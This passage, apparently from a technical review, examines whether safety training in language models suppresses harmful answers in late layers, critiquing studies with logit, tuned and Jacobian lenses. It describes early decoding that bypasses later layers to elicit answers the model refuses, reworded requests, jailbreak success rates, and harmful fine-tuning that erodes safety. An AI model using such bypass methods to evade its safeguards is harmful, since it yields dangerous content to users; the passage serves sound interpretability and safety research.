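Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, proposed an alternative in July 2026 that doesn't train a predictor. They measure how the final state responds when the state at layer ℓ changes slightly. The Jacobian is the matrix of these responses. They average it over 1,000 text samples, and over the effects on both the current token position and later ones:

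J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, meaning that later layers pass any change through unaltered.

The difference appears if we add a third coordinate, for harm, to the toy model, so that its state at layer 16 is (3, 1, 2). W_U gives this coordinate no weight, but the later layers add four times its value to the "Sorry" coordinate. At layer 16, the logit lens ranks "Sure" above "Sorry". The Jacobian lens accounts for the later layers, which change the state to (3, 9, 2), so it ranks "Sorry" first. Both readings are correct, because the logit lens decodes the state as it stands while the Jacobian lens decodes what later layers typically make of it.

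This complicates using the Jacobian lens to test the late-change hypothesis. If safety training taught the late layers to turn a harmful response into "Sorry", a lens computed from the aligned model would show a refusal at layer 16. A lens computed from the base model would show "Sure", even if the two models' states at that layer were identical.

Averaging can also hide a refusal. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that a network's response to a small change depends on the prompt and the token position. If the step from harm to "Sorry" operates in only 1% of the text used for the average, J_ℓ contains 0.04 instead of 4. The "Sorry" coordinate is then 1.08, and the refusal doesn't show up in the lens.

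Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known intermediate concept. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept most reliably on all six, though it beat the logit lens only modestly on two. On multi-step questions, removing the direction that the Jacobian lens gave for the concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other lenses.

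Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens predicts the next token less accurately than even the logit lens, partly because its readings include words the model might use later. A refusal such as "I can't help you build a bomb" contains the word "bomb", so a high reading for "bomb" is as consistent with a refusal as with instructions for building one.

The Jacobian lens is also noisy in early layers, and in the last few its readings switch to the token the model is about to output. Barez and colleagues put the useful range at about 38% to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A harmful concept may disappear from the readings after 92% because of this general switch, without being suppressed. *U-Space* (2026) compares the original lens with a variant called the R-lens, which gives cleaner readings in earlier layers.

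### Tokens as a stand-in for answers

All three lenses score single tokens, while a harmful answer consists of many. Rare technical words are often split into several tokens. If a tokeniser splits "methamphetamine" so that the first token is "meth", a high score for that token could also reflect a harmless word with the same beginning. Rana had the same problem and repeated the main analyses on the 1,071 of 2,500 prompts whose target was a single token, and the results held. Spelling variants also need attention, because "Sure", "sure" and "sure" with a leading space can be different tokens.

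Even when the logit lens correctly reads the first token at the end of the prompt, that token may not show whether the model will refuse. "I" opens both "I can't help with that" and "I'd be happy to help", and an answer that starts with "Sure" can still end in a refusal. Researchers can start both models' answers with the same words and read the next few positions too, but they still need to generate and judge whole answers to know what each model does.

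The logit lens is also biased towards some tokens regardless of the prompt. Belrose and colleagues measured this by comparing each token's average probability under the lens with that in the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap, measured as KL divergence, was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the logit lens's top tokens in early layers mostly fall outside the 1,000 most frequent, whereas the tuned lens favours frequent ones. The tuned lens still favoured frequent tokens when the paper's experiments changed how often those tokens influenced the lens's training, which suggests that the pattern comes from the model's states. With either lens, though, an early lead for a common opening such as "I" or "Sure" may have little to do with the request.

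When a token is missing from the logit lens output, that is also only weak evidence that the model lacks the related information. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tested models that take text, images and sound. In three of them, a trained classifier could detect misleading input from the model's internal states, but the logit lens never revealed it. Similarly, a middle layer where "Sorry" ranks low may still contain the information that leads to a refusal.

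### Controls for a safety study

Because several mechanisms can produce the same curve, a plot from one aligned model on harmful prompts proves little. The first thing to add is the base model, run on the same text, along with matched harmless requests. Suppose a harmful token's logit, measured against the vocabulary average, falls by 5 between layer 24 and the last layer of the aligned model. An innocent opening token falls by 3 on harmless requests. In the base model, the corresponding falls are 3.5 and 3. The part specific to both safety training and harmful requests is

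(5 − 3) − (3.5 − 3) = 1.5

so most of the original fall has some other explanation.

Rana's work shows why failures need to be compared with successes. In 90% of the cases where Qwen used a forbidden word, its attention was higher on that word in the instruction than on "Do not". The same was true in 93% of the cases where Qwen obeyed, so this pattern doesn't explain the failures. The first version of the paper didn't report how often such signs appeared in successes.

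To test whether a difference between two models comes from their hidden states or their readouts, researchers should decode each model's states with its own final normalisation and W_U, then decode both sets with a common readout. If the difference appears only with the models' own readouts, it comes from the readouts rather than the states. Researchers should try each model's readout as the common one, since either may suit one set of states better.

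For a tuned or Jacobian lens, the common readout has to include the learned or averaged matrices. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, handled this well. The ready-made Jacobian lens for Gemma came from the base model, so the study computed a new one from the instruction-tuned model and kept the base version as a second readout. Belrose and colleagues tested a tuned lens trained on LLaMA-13B on conversations with Vicuna-13B, a chat model built from LLaMA-13B. It worked about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. This is encouraging, but the transferred lens still used Vicuna's W_U, and an average over whole conversations could hide a failure at the few tokens that decide a refusal.

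Researchers should also choose their tokens and layers before seeing the results. Suppose they count a hit whenever any of 50 harmful tokens enters the top 100 of the 128,256 tokens in Llama-3's vocabulary. If ranks were random, the chance of at least one hit would be about 4% at one layer and about 37% across 12 independent layers. Neighbouring layers in a real model are similar, which lowers the 37% figure, but the lens's bias towards certain tokens can raise it.

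*Silent Dissent* fixed its range of layers in advance, removed tokens shared by competing answers, and subtracted the hit rate of an unrelated control answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) took its range of layers and one of its token groups from earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues, so its own labels couldn't influence those choices.

Finally, the logit lens provides only correlational evidence, so a causal claim needs an intervention. If a late component seems to suppress a harmful token, removing its contribution should bring that token back, and ideally the harmful answer too. Repeating the removal on harmless prompts shows whether the effect is specific to harm.

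An intervention that has little effect can also mislead. Rana replaced the state at the last prompt token with the state from a run without the instruction. Doing this in layers 0 to 17 changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. These early layers could still matter, because Rana left their states at all other token positions unchanged.

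## What the logit lens shows in aligned models

If an aligned model's late layers suppressed a harmful answer, the logit lens should show a token from that answer scoring high in the middle layers on a harmful request, and its logit then falling towards the output. The base model should show a smaller fall on the same text, or none. Researchers have applied the lens and related methods to aligned models several times since 2024, but instead of this logit they mostly tracked whether the model began to comply, when "sorry" became the top prediction, or how many hazardous words appeared among the top candidates. Any of these measures can suggest late suppression where there is none.

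### Answers decoded from earlier layers

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Who's asking?*, tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request would answer it if they bypassed its later layers. They used the 40-layer Llama 2 13B chat. The model refused all the AdvBench requests as written, so the researchers had another language model reword the requests to sound less obviously harmful, and tested 100 of the reworded versions. Without any intervention, the chat model answered 39% of these. About 10% of the reworded requests had become harmless, which probably explains some of the answers.

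Their method, early decoding, uses the logit lens to choose the first token of the answer. They took one layer's state at the last prompt token and sent it straight to the end of the network to get this first token. The full model then wrote the rest. They repeated this for every other layer from 5 to 39.

Decoding from layer 25, the most effective single layer, gave a response rate of 40%, only one percentage point above normal output. The rate reached 55% when Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted a request as answered if decoding from any layer above 13 produced an answer. They conclude that different layers guard against different attacks, since bypassing each one seems to release answers to different requests.

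The 55% figure is hard to interpret because each request had 13 attempts, while the normal model had one. If each attempt independently had a 2.3% chance of turning a refusal into an answer, for reasons unrelated to what that layer contains, 13 attempts would be enough to raise 39% to about 55%. A fairer comparison would sample 13 answers per request from the normal model.

The results for early decoding alone don't support Ghandeharioun and colleagues' further claim that it can recover harmful information from most refusals. If the 55 requests answered with early decoding include the 39 that the model answers normally, early decoding produced answers to 16 of the 61 refused requests, about a quarter. Pooled response rates were higher when the researchers combined early decoding with changes to the model's impression of the user.

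An automatic judge counted an output as a "response" if it started to answer or showed willingness to, so "Sure, I can help with that" would qualify even though it contains no harmful information. Human raters who labelled outputs as harmful, safe or uninformative agreed only moderately with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.415 among the raters and 0.378 with the automatic judge included. Both figures leave out outputs rated uninformative, so they don't show how well the judge handles garbled text, which decoding from a middle layer might well produce.

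The design also can't show that the harmful answer was present in layer 25. Early decoding changes only the first token. The full model, including its late layers, generates everything after that, and a different opening may be enough to change what follows. The results show that some middle layers favour openings other than a refusal, but the experiment didn't include a base model, which might favour the same openings.

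Another experiment in the same paper is more informative about depth. Ghandeharioun and colleagues computed vectors that represent kinds of user, such as selfish or altruistic, and added them to the model's states or subtracted them. The effect was largest at layer 13, a third of the way through the network, where subtracting the "selfish" vector raised the response rate from 39% to 52%. When they used the model to translate its altered states into words, the resulting text gave more innocent interpretations of the same requests.

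Refusal in this model therefore depends partly on how relatively early layers represent the user and the request. This counts against a late filter that blocks harmful words regardless of what earlier layers have computed. It is consistent with late layers that suppress an answer only when the state they receive represents the request as suspicious.

### When refusal words appear

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024), Zhou, Yu and colleagues asked at what depth an aligned model starts to favour refusal (this is not the team behind *LIMA*). They studied base and chat models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

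Zhou and colleagues first trained simple classifiers to tell malicious prompts from normal ones, using the hidden state at the last prompt token. Accuracy was close to chance before the first layer, approached 80% after it and exceeded 95% a few layers later. The classifiers did about equally well on base and chat models, which the researchers take as evidence that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining.

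The classifiers may have learned to detect something simpler than whether a prompt is ethical. The malicious prompts came from three safety benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so the two sets could differ in style, length and topic. Accuracy of nearly 80% after a single layer suggests that individual words reveal much about which set a prompt belongs to. Chance performance before the first layer doesn't rule this out, because at that stage the state reflects only the prompt's last token. However, accuracy was similar for base and chat models, which fits the idea that safety training may add refusal to an existing ability to recognise harmful requests.

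Zhou and colleagues then applied the logit lens to Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 32 layers. The first few layers gave meaningless tokens. From about layer 16 to layer 24, the top tokens took on an emotional tone, negative for malicious prompts (such as "sorry" and "unsafe") and positive for normal ones (such as "glad"). The last layers turned these into standard openings for a refusal or an answer. The middle layers of the base model, Llama-2-7B, instead favoured the same formatting words, such as "answer", for both kinds of prompt.

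The two models' readings diverge from about halfway through the network. This is evidence against the version of the hypothesis in which the aligned model's middle layers look like the base model's and refusal appears only at the end. But the models also received different inputs. The chat model received its official chat template, and the base model received plain text ending in a line break. The lack of negative words in the base model's readings is also only weak evidence that it had no similar reaction.

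To compare models, Zhou and colleagues measured how uniform each model's readings were across malicious prompts. For each layer, they took the top five tokens on every prompt and found the five that appeared most often overall. The score is the share of prompts on which each of those five appeared, averaged over the five. A score of 1 means that every prompt produced the same five tokens. The table gives each model's average score over eight middle-to-late layers. It also gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded when asked plainly and when disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safety training.

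| Model | Uniformity score | Plain requests that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 0.81 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.66 | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.54 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 0.48 | 7.3% | 68.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 0.41 | 38.7% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna-13b | 0.36 | 4.6% | 48.2% |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.25 | 11.4% | 65.3% |

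Models with more uniform readings tended to behave more safely. The reported correlations are −0.52 for plain requests and −0.81 for jailbreaks. With only seven models, a correlation of −0.52 could easily be due to chance. The stronger correlation mostly reflects the difference between Meta's three Llama chat models and the other four, and the two groups differ in much besides their middle layers. Llama-3 and the newer Mistral have similar scores (0.54 and 0.48), yet jailbreaks succeeded 0.7% of the time on Llama-3 and 68.2% on Mistral. The score also doesn't take meaning into account, so a model whose middle layers always favoured "answer" would score highly.

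Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) later measured more precisely when a refusal word takes the lead. Their paper, *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, is mainly about keeping refusals stable when tokens are chosen with a lot of randomness. They traced 17 refusals by the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all of which began "I'm sorry, but I". They tracked the rank of "sorry" and of the token that starts the refusal itself, which was "cannot", "can" (in "can't") or "don" (in "don't").

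| Layer | Refusals with "sorry" ranked first | Refusals with "cannot", "can" or "don" ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| 22 | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Last | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

"Sorry" always first reached the top rank at layer 22 or 23, about 80% of the way through the model. The timing of the other token varied more, ranging from layer 19 to layer 27 in nine of the ten refusals that Howard and colleagues plot in detail.

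A correct reading of the last layer should match all 17, rather than 15, because the model generated these refusals by choosing its most probable token at every step. The two mismatches may come from small numerical differences between the run that generated the text and the run used to analyse it. They don't affect the result for "sorry".

The late lead for "sorry" doesn't show that the refusal is determined at layer 22, because the response already begins with "I'm" when the model predicts "sorry". When it predicts "cannot", the response already reads "I'm sorry, but I", which even a base model would probably continue with a refusal. The traces cover only the instruct model, so they can't show whether safety training changed the layer at which these words take the lead.

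Other results in the paper suggest that the relevant information is available sooner. A simple classifier could predict whether a model would refuse from the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, with an AUROC of at least 0.992 in all seven models tested. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is chance.) In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another classifier could identify the type of harm in a request with an average AUROC of 0.903 at the first layer, rising only to 0.937 at layer 22.

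Howard and colleagues state that their lens readings don't identify the point at which refusal is caused. Late timing may also be normal for this model. In Rana's experiments on the same model, harmless forbidden words such as "Paris" peaked around layer 25. The next-token prediction also tends to settle later in instruction-tuned models than in base models. Researchers would need to measure when ordinary opening words appear on harmless requests before treating layer 22 as special to refusal.

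### Hazardous words behind a refusal

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for the harmful content itself. They trained two versions of Qwen1.5 at each of three sizes (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters). One version received safety training on 1,000 examples. The other was first trained to give harmful answers to the same 1,000 prompts, then received the same safety training. Afterward, both versions looked equally safe, giving harmful answers to fewer than 0.5% of 320 requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

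Yang and colleagues then read each model's states with a Jacobian lens while it answered 800 harmful prompts. At four points in each answer, they listed the lens's top 20 tokens at every layer. A language model labeled whether each token was relevant to the request and what role it played, without being given the model or layer it came from. They counted the tokens that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, and averaged the counts over layers between 45% and 90% of the model's depth.

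At 4 billion parameters, the version with earlier harmful training had 0.106 more of these tokens per list of 20, or about one extra token in every nine or ten lists. The gap was positive in all eight categories of harm. Averaging the published category figures gives a gap of about 0.07 for each of the other two sizes. The gap was negative in one category at 0.5 billion parameters and in two at 7 billion. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the gap peaked at 0.255 near the middle of the network, while in the others it peaked closer to the output.

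The size of the gap depends heavily on the lens. Yang and colleagues checked this on one training run per model size, so the top row of the table differs slightly from the averages above.

| Lens | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens computed separately for each version | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| Logit lens | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |
| One Jacobian lens from the original model, used for both versions | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |

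With the plain logit lens, the gap disappears in the smallest model and is less than half as large in the other two. Using one Jacobian lens for both versions makes the gap larger, so separate lenses alone don't explain it. The readouts still differ between versions, because each kept its own final normalisation and unembedding matrix.

*DANGERLENS* compares two aligned models with different training histories. It provides evidence that harmful training leaves traces that later safety training doesn't fully remove. Because both models went through safety training, the comparison can't show what that training changes in the late layers. That would require comparing an aligned model with the same model before safety training.

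A hazardous word in the lens output may also show only that the model has identified what the request is about, which it must do to refuse for the right reason. While the 4-billion-parameter model refused, the lens showed "credentials" on a request about unauthorised access and "phishing" on a request involving deception. The judge was supposed to distinguish harmful means from recognition of a hazard, but "phishing" is both a method of attack and the reason for refusing. Human reviewers confirmed that 107 of the 110 explicit hazard terms in their sample were relevant to the request, but they did not check the role that the judge assigned to each term.

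Each version also wrote its own refusals, so if one tended to explain in more detail what it was refusing, its lens readings would contain more hazardous words for that reason alone. In the six examples that Yang and colleagues describe, the hazardous word appears in neither the prompt nor the refusal. However, they chose these examples partly because the same word appeared in a harmful answer after further training.

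Yang and colleagues also gave both versions further harmful training to see how quickly their safety broke down. After 200 examples, the 4-billion-parameter version with earlier harmful training answered 44.8% of HarmBench requests harmfully, compared with 32.9% for the other version. After 800 examples, both answered about 43.5% harmfully. At 7 billion parameters, a gap of 5.7 percentage points remained after 1,000 examples. So the models' earlier training affected how they responded to new training, even though their refusals had looked the same. The earlier harmful training could have separately produced both this difference and the hazardous words in the readings, so the result doesn't show that the words caused the difference.

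### Reasoning models show the reverse

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In these models, the late layers can favour an agreeable opening over a refusal. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that developers trained them on its outputs, with ordinary instruct models from the same families. (The team is not the one behind *DANGERLENS*.)

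When the reasoning models produced their first token on harmful requests, the logit lens showed "Okay" and "Alright" rising to the top ranks in the deep layers while the refusal tokens "Sorry" and "I" dropped. "I" counts as a refusal token because the instruct models often begin refusals with "I'm sorry". The table shows the top three tokens in the last three layers. The figures probably come from the Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters, which has 32 layers.

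| Rank | Layer 30 | Layer 31 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "okay" (0.31) | "Okay" (0.64) | "Okay" (0.55) |
| 2 | "Okay" (0.31) | "Alright" (0.21) | "Alright" (0.45) |
| 3 | "Alright" (0.11) | "okay" (0.09) | "I" (0.00) |

The late layers promoted "Okay" whether the model went on to refuse or to give harmful instructions, so the word doesn't signal compliance here. These models begin their reasoning with it, perhaps because the reasoning texts they were trained on often begin that way. A researcher who treated "Okay" as the start of a harmful answer would wrongly conclude that the late layers promote harm even in runs that end in a refusal.

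Yang and colleagues describe the drop in refusal tokens as suppression, but ranks and probabilities can't establish that. In the last layer, "I" is still the third most likely token. Its probability rounds to 0.00, so it is below 0.005, and its logit is at least 4.7 below that of "Okay" (ln(0.55 / 0.005) ≈ 4.7). A rise in the logit of "Okay" could account for all of that difference.

The first token affects whether these models go on to give a harmful answer. When Yang and colleagues forced the first token to be "Safety", harmful answers on StrongReject fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen-based 7-billion-parameter model, and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based one. Adding a refusal direction to the states at that position had a similar effect.

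They also measured how far each model's states pointed along that direction. Throughout the prompt, the reasoning models partly matched their instruct counterparts, but the two diverged sharply at the first generated token. The Llama-based model's measurement also dropped noticeably on harmless requests, so part of the drop may come from starting a chain of thought rather than from anything related to safety.

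### Survey answers that survive a refusal

The idea that alignment blocks an answer the model already has also appears in work on opinions. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models 864 survey questions about values in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the answers with real survey data. They focused on 29 questions about subjects that safety training often targets, such as LGBTQ+ acceptance and domestic violence. They claim that the model forms an answer and something near the output stops it, which they call the alignment veto. The same mechanism is claimed for weapon instructions, although the survey answers aren't dangerous in that way.

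To find the hidden answer, they took the last layer's logits at the first token of a refusal, kept only the valid options on the survey scale and converted those into probabilities. They then compared the expected answer with the average human answer:

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − human average| / (top of scale − bottom of scale)

On the 29 sensitive questions, the hidden answers behind refusals scored 0.718 and the freely given answers scored 0.690. The hidden answers were more accurate in 19 of 23 aligned models.

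This method reads only the last layer, so by itself it can't show where in the network the refusal arose. It also can't distinguish suppression of the answers from promotion of the refusal. Suppose alignment raises a refusal token's logit to 8 and leaves two survey options at 4 and 2. Considering only the two options, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. These would be the same if alignment had instead lowered both options' logits by 5 and left the refusal token alone. The results do suggest that alignment left the relative scores of the options largely intact, which would be unlikely if late layers had specifically suppressed the accurate option.

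The difference in accuracy is small, and it comes from comparing refused questions with a different set of answered ones. Models may have refused more often on questions where the human average was easier to predict. Zahraei and colleagues did not find the same difference in average accuracy when they expanded the set to 222 sensitive questions.

Zahraei and colleagues' evidence about late layers comes from probes, simple models that they trained to predict differences between countries from the internal states. In layers 2 and 3, the probes explained about 6% to 14% of the variation (R² of 0.06 to 0.14). In layers 28 to 32, R² was negative, which means only that the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Zahraei and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the late layers invert the cultural information, but it can also happen when a probe fails to generalise to new data.

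They describe the link between alignment training and the late-layer pattern as suggestive, because neither the probes nor their logit-lens analysis included a base model, which might show the same pattern. They do compare behaviour across training stages. In OLMo-32B, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. The answers it did give became no less accurate overall, with accuracy going from 0.599 to 0.670 and then 0.667.

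Another of their experiments points to the middle of the network. In Tulu-3-8B, they used a sparse autoencoder at layer 17 of 32 to find a direction that was active on 28.6% of sensitive questions and on no benign ones. They retrained the autoencoder 30 times and removed the corresponding direction each time. On average, this raised the model's predicted survey answer, as read by the logit lens at that layer, by 0.292 points. However, the answer rose in only 16 of the 30 repetitions, and the same kind of direction had no reliable effect in OLMo or Llama.

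Zahraei and colleagues also intervened while models were generating text. Changing the strength of a refusal direction moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100%, and with the direction removed, the model gave the answer its logits had favoured. They also copied internal states from a run where the model answered about one country into a run where it refused to answer about another. This changed the decision in 42 of 48 cases, while copying from the refused run into the answered run changed it in 7 of 48. The copying test covered only eight questions in one model. These experiments support the claim that the answer is available even when the model refuses, but not the claim that the late layers block it.

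### Which tokens rose and which fell

None of these studies shows a harmful token's own logit falling because of safety training. The clearest results are about refusal tokens rising.

| Study | Models | What the researchers followed | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues | Llama 2 13B chat | Willingness to answer after decoding the first token early | More answers when pooled over layers; no individual token tracked |
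| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, base and chat | Top tokens in the middle layers | Refusal-related tokens rise in the chat model only |
| Howard and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ranks of "sorry" and the start of the refusal clause | Refusal tokens rise |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen1.5, two aligned versions | Hazardous words among the top 20 | More such words after earlier harmful training |
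| Yang and colleagues | Reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Ranks of opening tokens | "Okay" and "Alright" rise; refusal tokens drop in rank |
| Zahraei and colleagues | 26 models | Relative scores of survey answers at the last layer | Answers keep a plausible order behind a refusal |

Only the comparison of Llama-2-7B with its chat version includes lens readings from both a base model and an aligned one, and these differ from the middle of the network onwards. The only tokens reported to drop in the late layers are refusal tokens in reasoning models, and that drop was measured in ranks and probabilities rather than logits. The logits of harmful tokens may still fall somewhat in the late layers of aligned models, but these readings can't distinguish such a fall from a rise in the logits of the tokens that replace them.

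## Late suppression that has nothing to do with safety training

A word's score rising in the middle layers and then falling towards the output is evidence of a safety mechanism only to the extent that this pattern is rarer in models without one. Suppose the logit lens shows the pattern in 80% of models whose late layers suppress harmful answers, and in 60% of models whose late layers don't. Seeing it in a model would multiply the odds that its late layers suppress harmful answers by 80/60, or about 1.33. That would raise a probability of 50% to only about 57%.

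Nobody has measured these two percentages, but the second is unlikely to be small. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* describes language models in general as guessing early and revising heavily in later layers. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining interpretability tools to non-experts, cautions that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. In models that had no safety training, researchers have also found components that lower the scores of likely words just before the output.

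### A head that suppresses repeated words

GPT-2 Small is a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019 and trained only to continue web text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied an attention head in its second-to-last layer. Given the text "All's fair in love and", the head works as follows:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, in this case "love".
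2. The head detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
3. It adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love".

The correct word, "war", becomes more probable because a component lowers the competing word's own logit, which is suppression in the strict sense.

McDougall and colleagues found the mechanism in the head's weights. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when a state predicted a token, the head attended to that token more than to any other. For 84.7%, when the head attended to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits it lowered most.

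They then removed everything the head did except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect on the output remained:

share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

D_kept is the average change in the model's predictions, measured as KL divergence, when only the head's copy suppression remains. D_removed is the same measure when the head's direct contribution to the output is replaced by its average value. By this comparison, copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on ordinary web text. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head activates or how strongly.

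Copy suppression could easily be mistaken for a safety mechanism, because harmful requests usually name the harmful thing. If a user asks how to build a bomb and the middle layers predict "bomb", a copy suppression head would lower that word's logit just as it would lower the logit of "shed" in a request about building a shed. To tell the two mechanisms apart, researchers can track hazardous words that don't appear in the prompt, or compare hazardous and harmless words that do.

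Such heads also complicate experiments that remove components. In one sentence-completion task, GPT-2 Small relies on three heads that copy a name from earlier in the text. When researchers removed those heads, later components partly compensated. Two copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they no longer had a copied name to suppress. Removing a middle-layer component that promotes a harmful word might similarly weaken the late suppression of that word, so the output could change less than expected.

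### Neurons that lower probabilities at the end

MLPs contain suppressing components too. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, an earlier paper than the one on the Jacobian lens, studied individual neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector w_out to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron activates. Ignoring the final normalisation, its effect on all the logits is proportional to

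W_U · w_out

Some neurons, called prediction neurons, raise the logits of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and barely affect the rest. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set instead.

In five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting weights, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onwards. At the very end, the balance shifted suddenly towards suppression neurons. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

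Suppression neurons activated far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. A neuron that lowers the logits of years, for example, tended to activate just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model combines many neurons, some raising the logits of a set of tokens and others lowering them, to reach a better-calibrated estimate. (In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 70% of the tokens given a 70% probability are correct.) A late component can therefore lower the logit of a token that the model still outputs.

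The same paper describes entropy neurons, which change how confident the model is while largely preserving the order of the tokens. One such neuron, in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, adds a large vector in directions that W_U maps to nearly zero. This increases the norm of the state, so the final normalisation scales down everything else in it.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and −2, which average 0. If an entropy neuron doubles the divisor in the normalisation, the logits become 1 and −1, and the first token's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Its logit falls by 1 relative to the average, although no component wrote against that token. Measuring logits against the vocabulary average doesn't remove this effect, so researchers also need to check whether the harmful token fell by more than other tokens that started with similar logits.

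Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated the effect by setting the neuron to particular values. They caution that this doesn't establish that the model normally uses the neuron to control its confidence, and in some cases activating it more strongly had the opposite effect.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that pretrained models have four overlapping stages of processing, and they place these neurons within that account. A model first combines neighbouring tokens into words and names, then builds more abstract features, then turns those features into candidate next tokens. In the last stage, which they call residual sharpening, it removes features that are no longer useful and adjusts the final probabilities.

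Lad and colleagues tested 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, none larger than 6.9 billion parameters. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the layers, while suppression neurons were most concentrated in the final layers of every model. In some Pythia models, the logit lens's probabilities became more spread out in the last layers, which suggests those layers were reducing confidence in the leading tokens. Lad and colleagues present the four stages as a hypothesis. Their averages over a million tokens could also hide different behaviour for particular kinds of token.

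All these findings come from older and mostly small models, so the details may not carry over to current ones. In the gated MLPs of Llama and Qwen, for instance, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the same neuron can raise the logits of a set of tokens on one prompt and lower them on another. Its output weights alone therefore don't show whether it suppresses anything.

### When a user forbids a word

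Rana's experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show a late fall in a current type of model, again for harmless words. The model had to answer questions such as "The capital of France is ___" in one word, with or without an instruction not to use the obvious answer. Without the instruction, it gave the obvious answer a probability of at least 0.8 on 903 of the 2,500 prompts. With the instruction, it avoided that answer on 465 of these 903 prompts and used it on the other 438.

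| Outcome | Probability without the instruction | Probability with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Used the forbidden word | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The probabilities are for the first token of the forbidden word. In the logit lens, the two groups looked the same through the early and middle layers and separated only in the last six of the 28 layers (22 to 27, counting from 0). Part of the difference at the end exists by definition, because the model can only use the forbidden word if its probability stays high.

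Rana also measured how much the last layer's components changed the forbidden word's raw logit. When the model obeyed, the MLP added 9.7 and the attention heads subtracted only 1.2, so the layer raised the logit by about 8.5. When it disobeyed, the MLP added 12.4 and the heads subtracted 0.8. These figures have no reference point, such as the average change across the vocabulary, but competing words probably gained more when the model obeyed.

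Rana's activation patching gives better evidence that the instruction takes effect late. Replacing the state after layer 27, the last layer, with the state from a run without the instruction replaces the model's output, so it fully undoes the instruction's effect. In a sample of 125 cases where the model followed the instruction, this raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38. The same replacement after layer 25 raised it by at most 0.07, so the last two layers must have recreated most of the suppression, presumably by attending to the instruction at earlier positions in the text.

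A late mechanism that keeps a word out of the answer can therefore act on a harmless word like "Paris" as well as on a dangerous one. However, Rana didn't test the base version of Qwen, so the mechanism could have come from pretraining, instruction tuning or safety training.

Other instruction-tuned models don't all show a late fall, so one model family is a poor guide to what is normal in another. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. It tracks the gap between logit-lens readings in non-sycophantic and sycophantic cases, and treats a late narrowing as a sign that the model moved towards the correct answer before agreeing with the user. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, the gap peaked at 20.1, 73% of the way through the layers, and then narrowed. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, it didn't peak until 94%, at 6.6, and in Llama-3.1-70B it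 grew all the way to the last layer.

### Wrong counts and misleading examples

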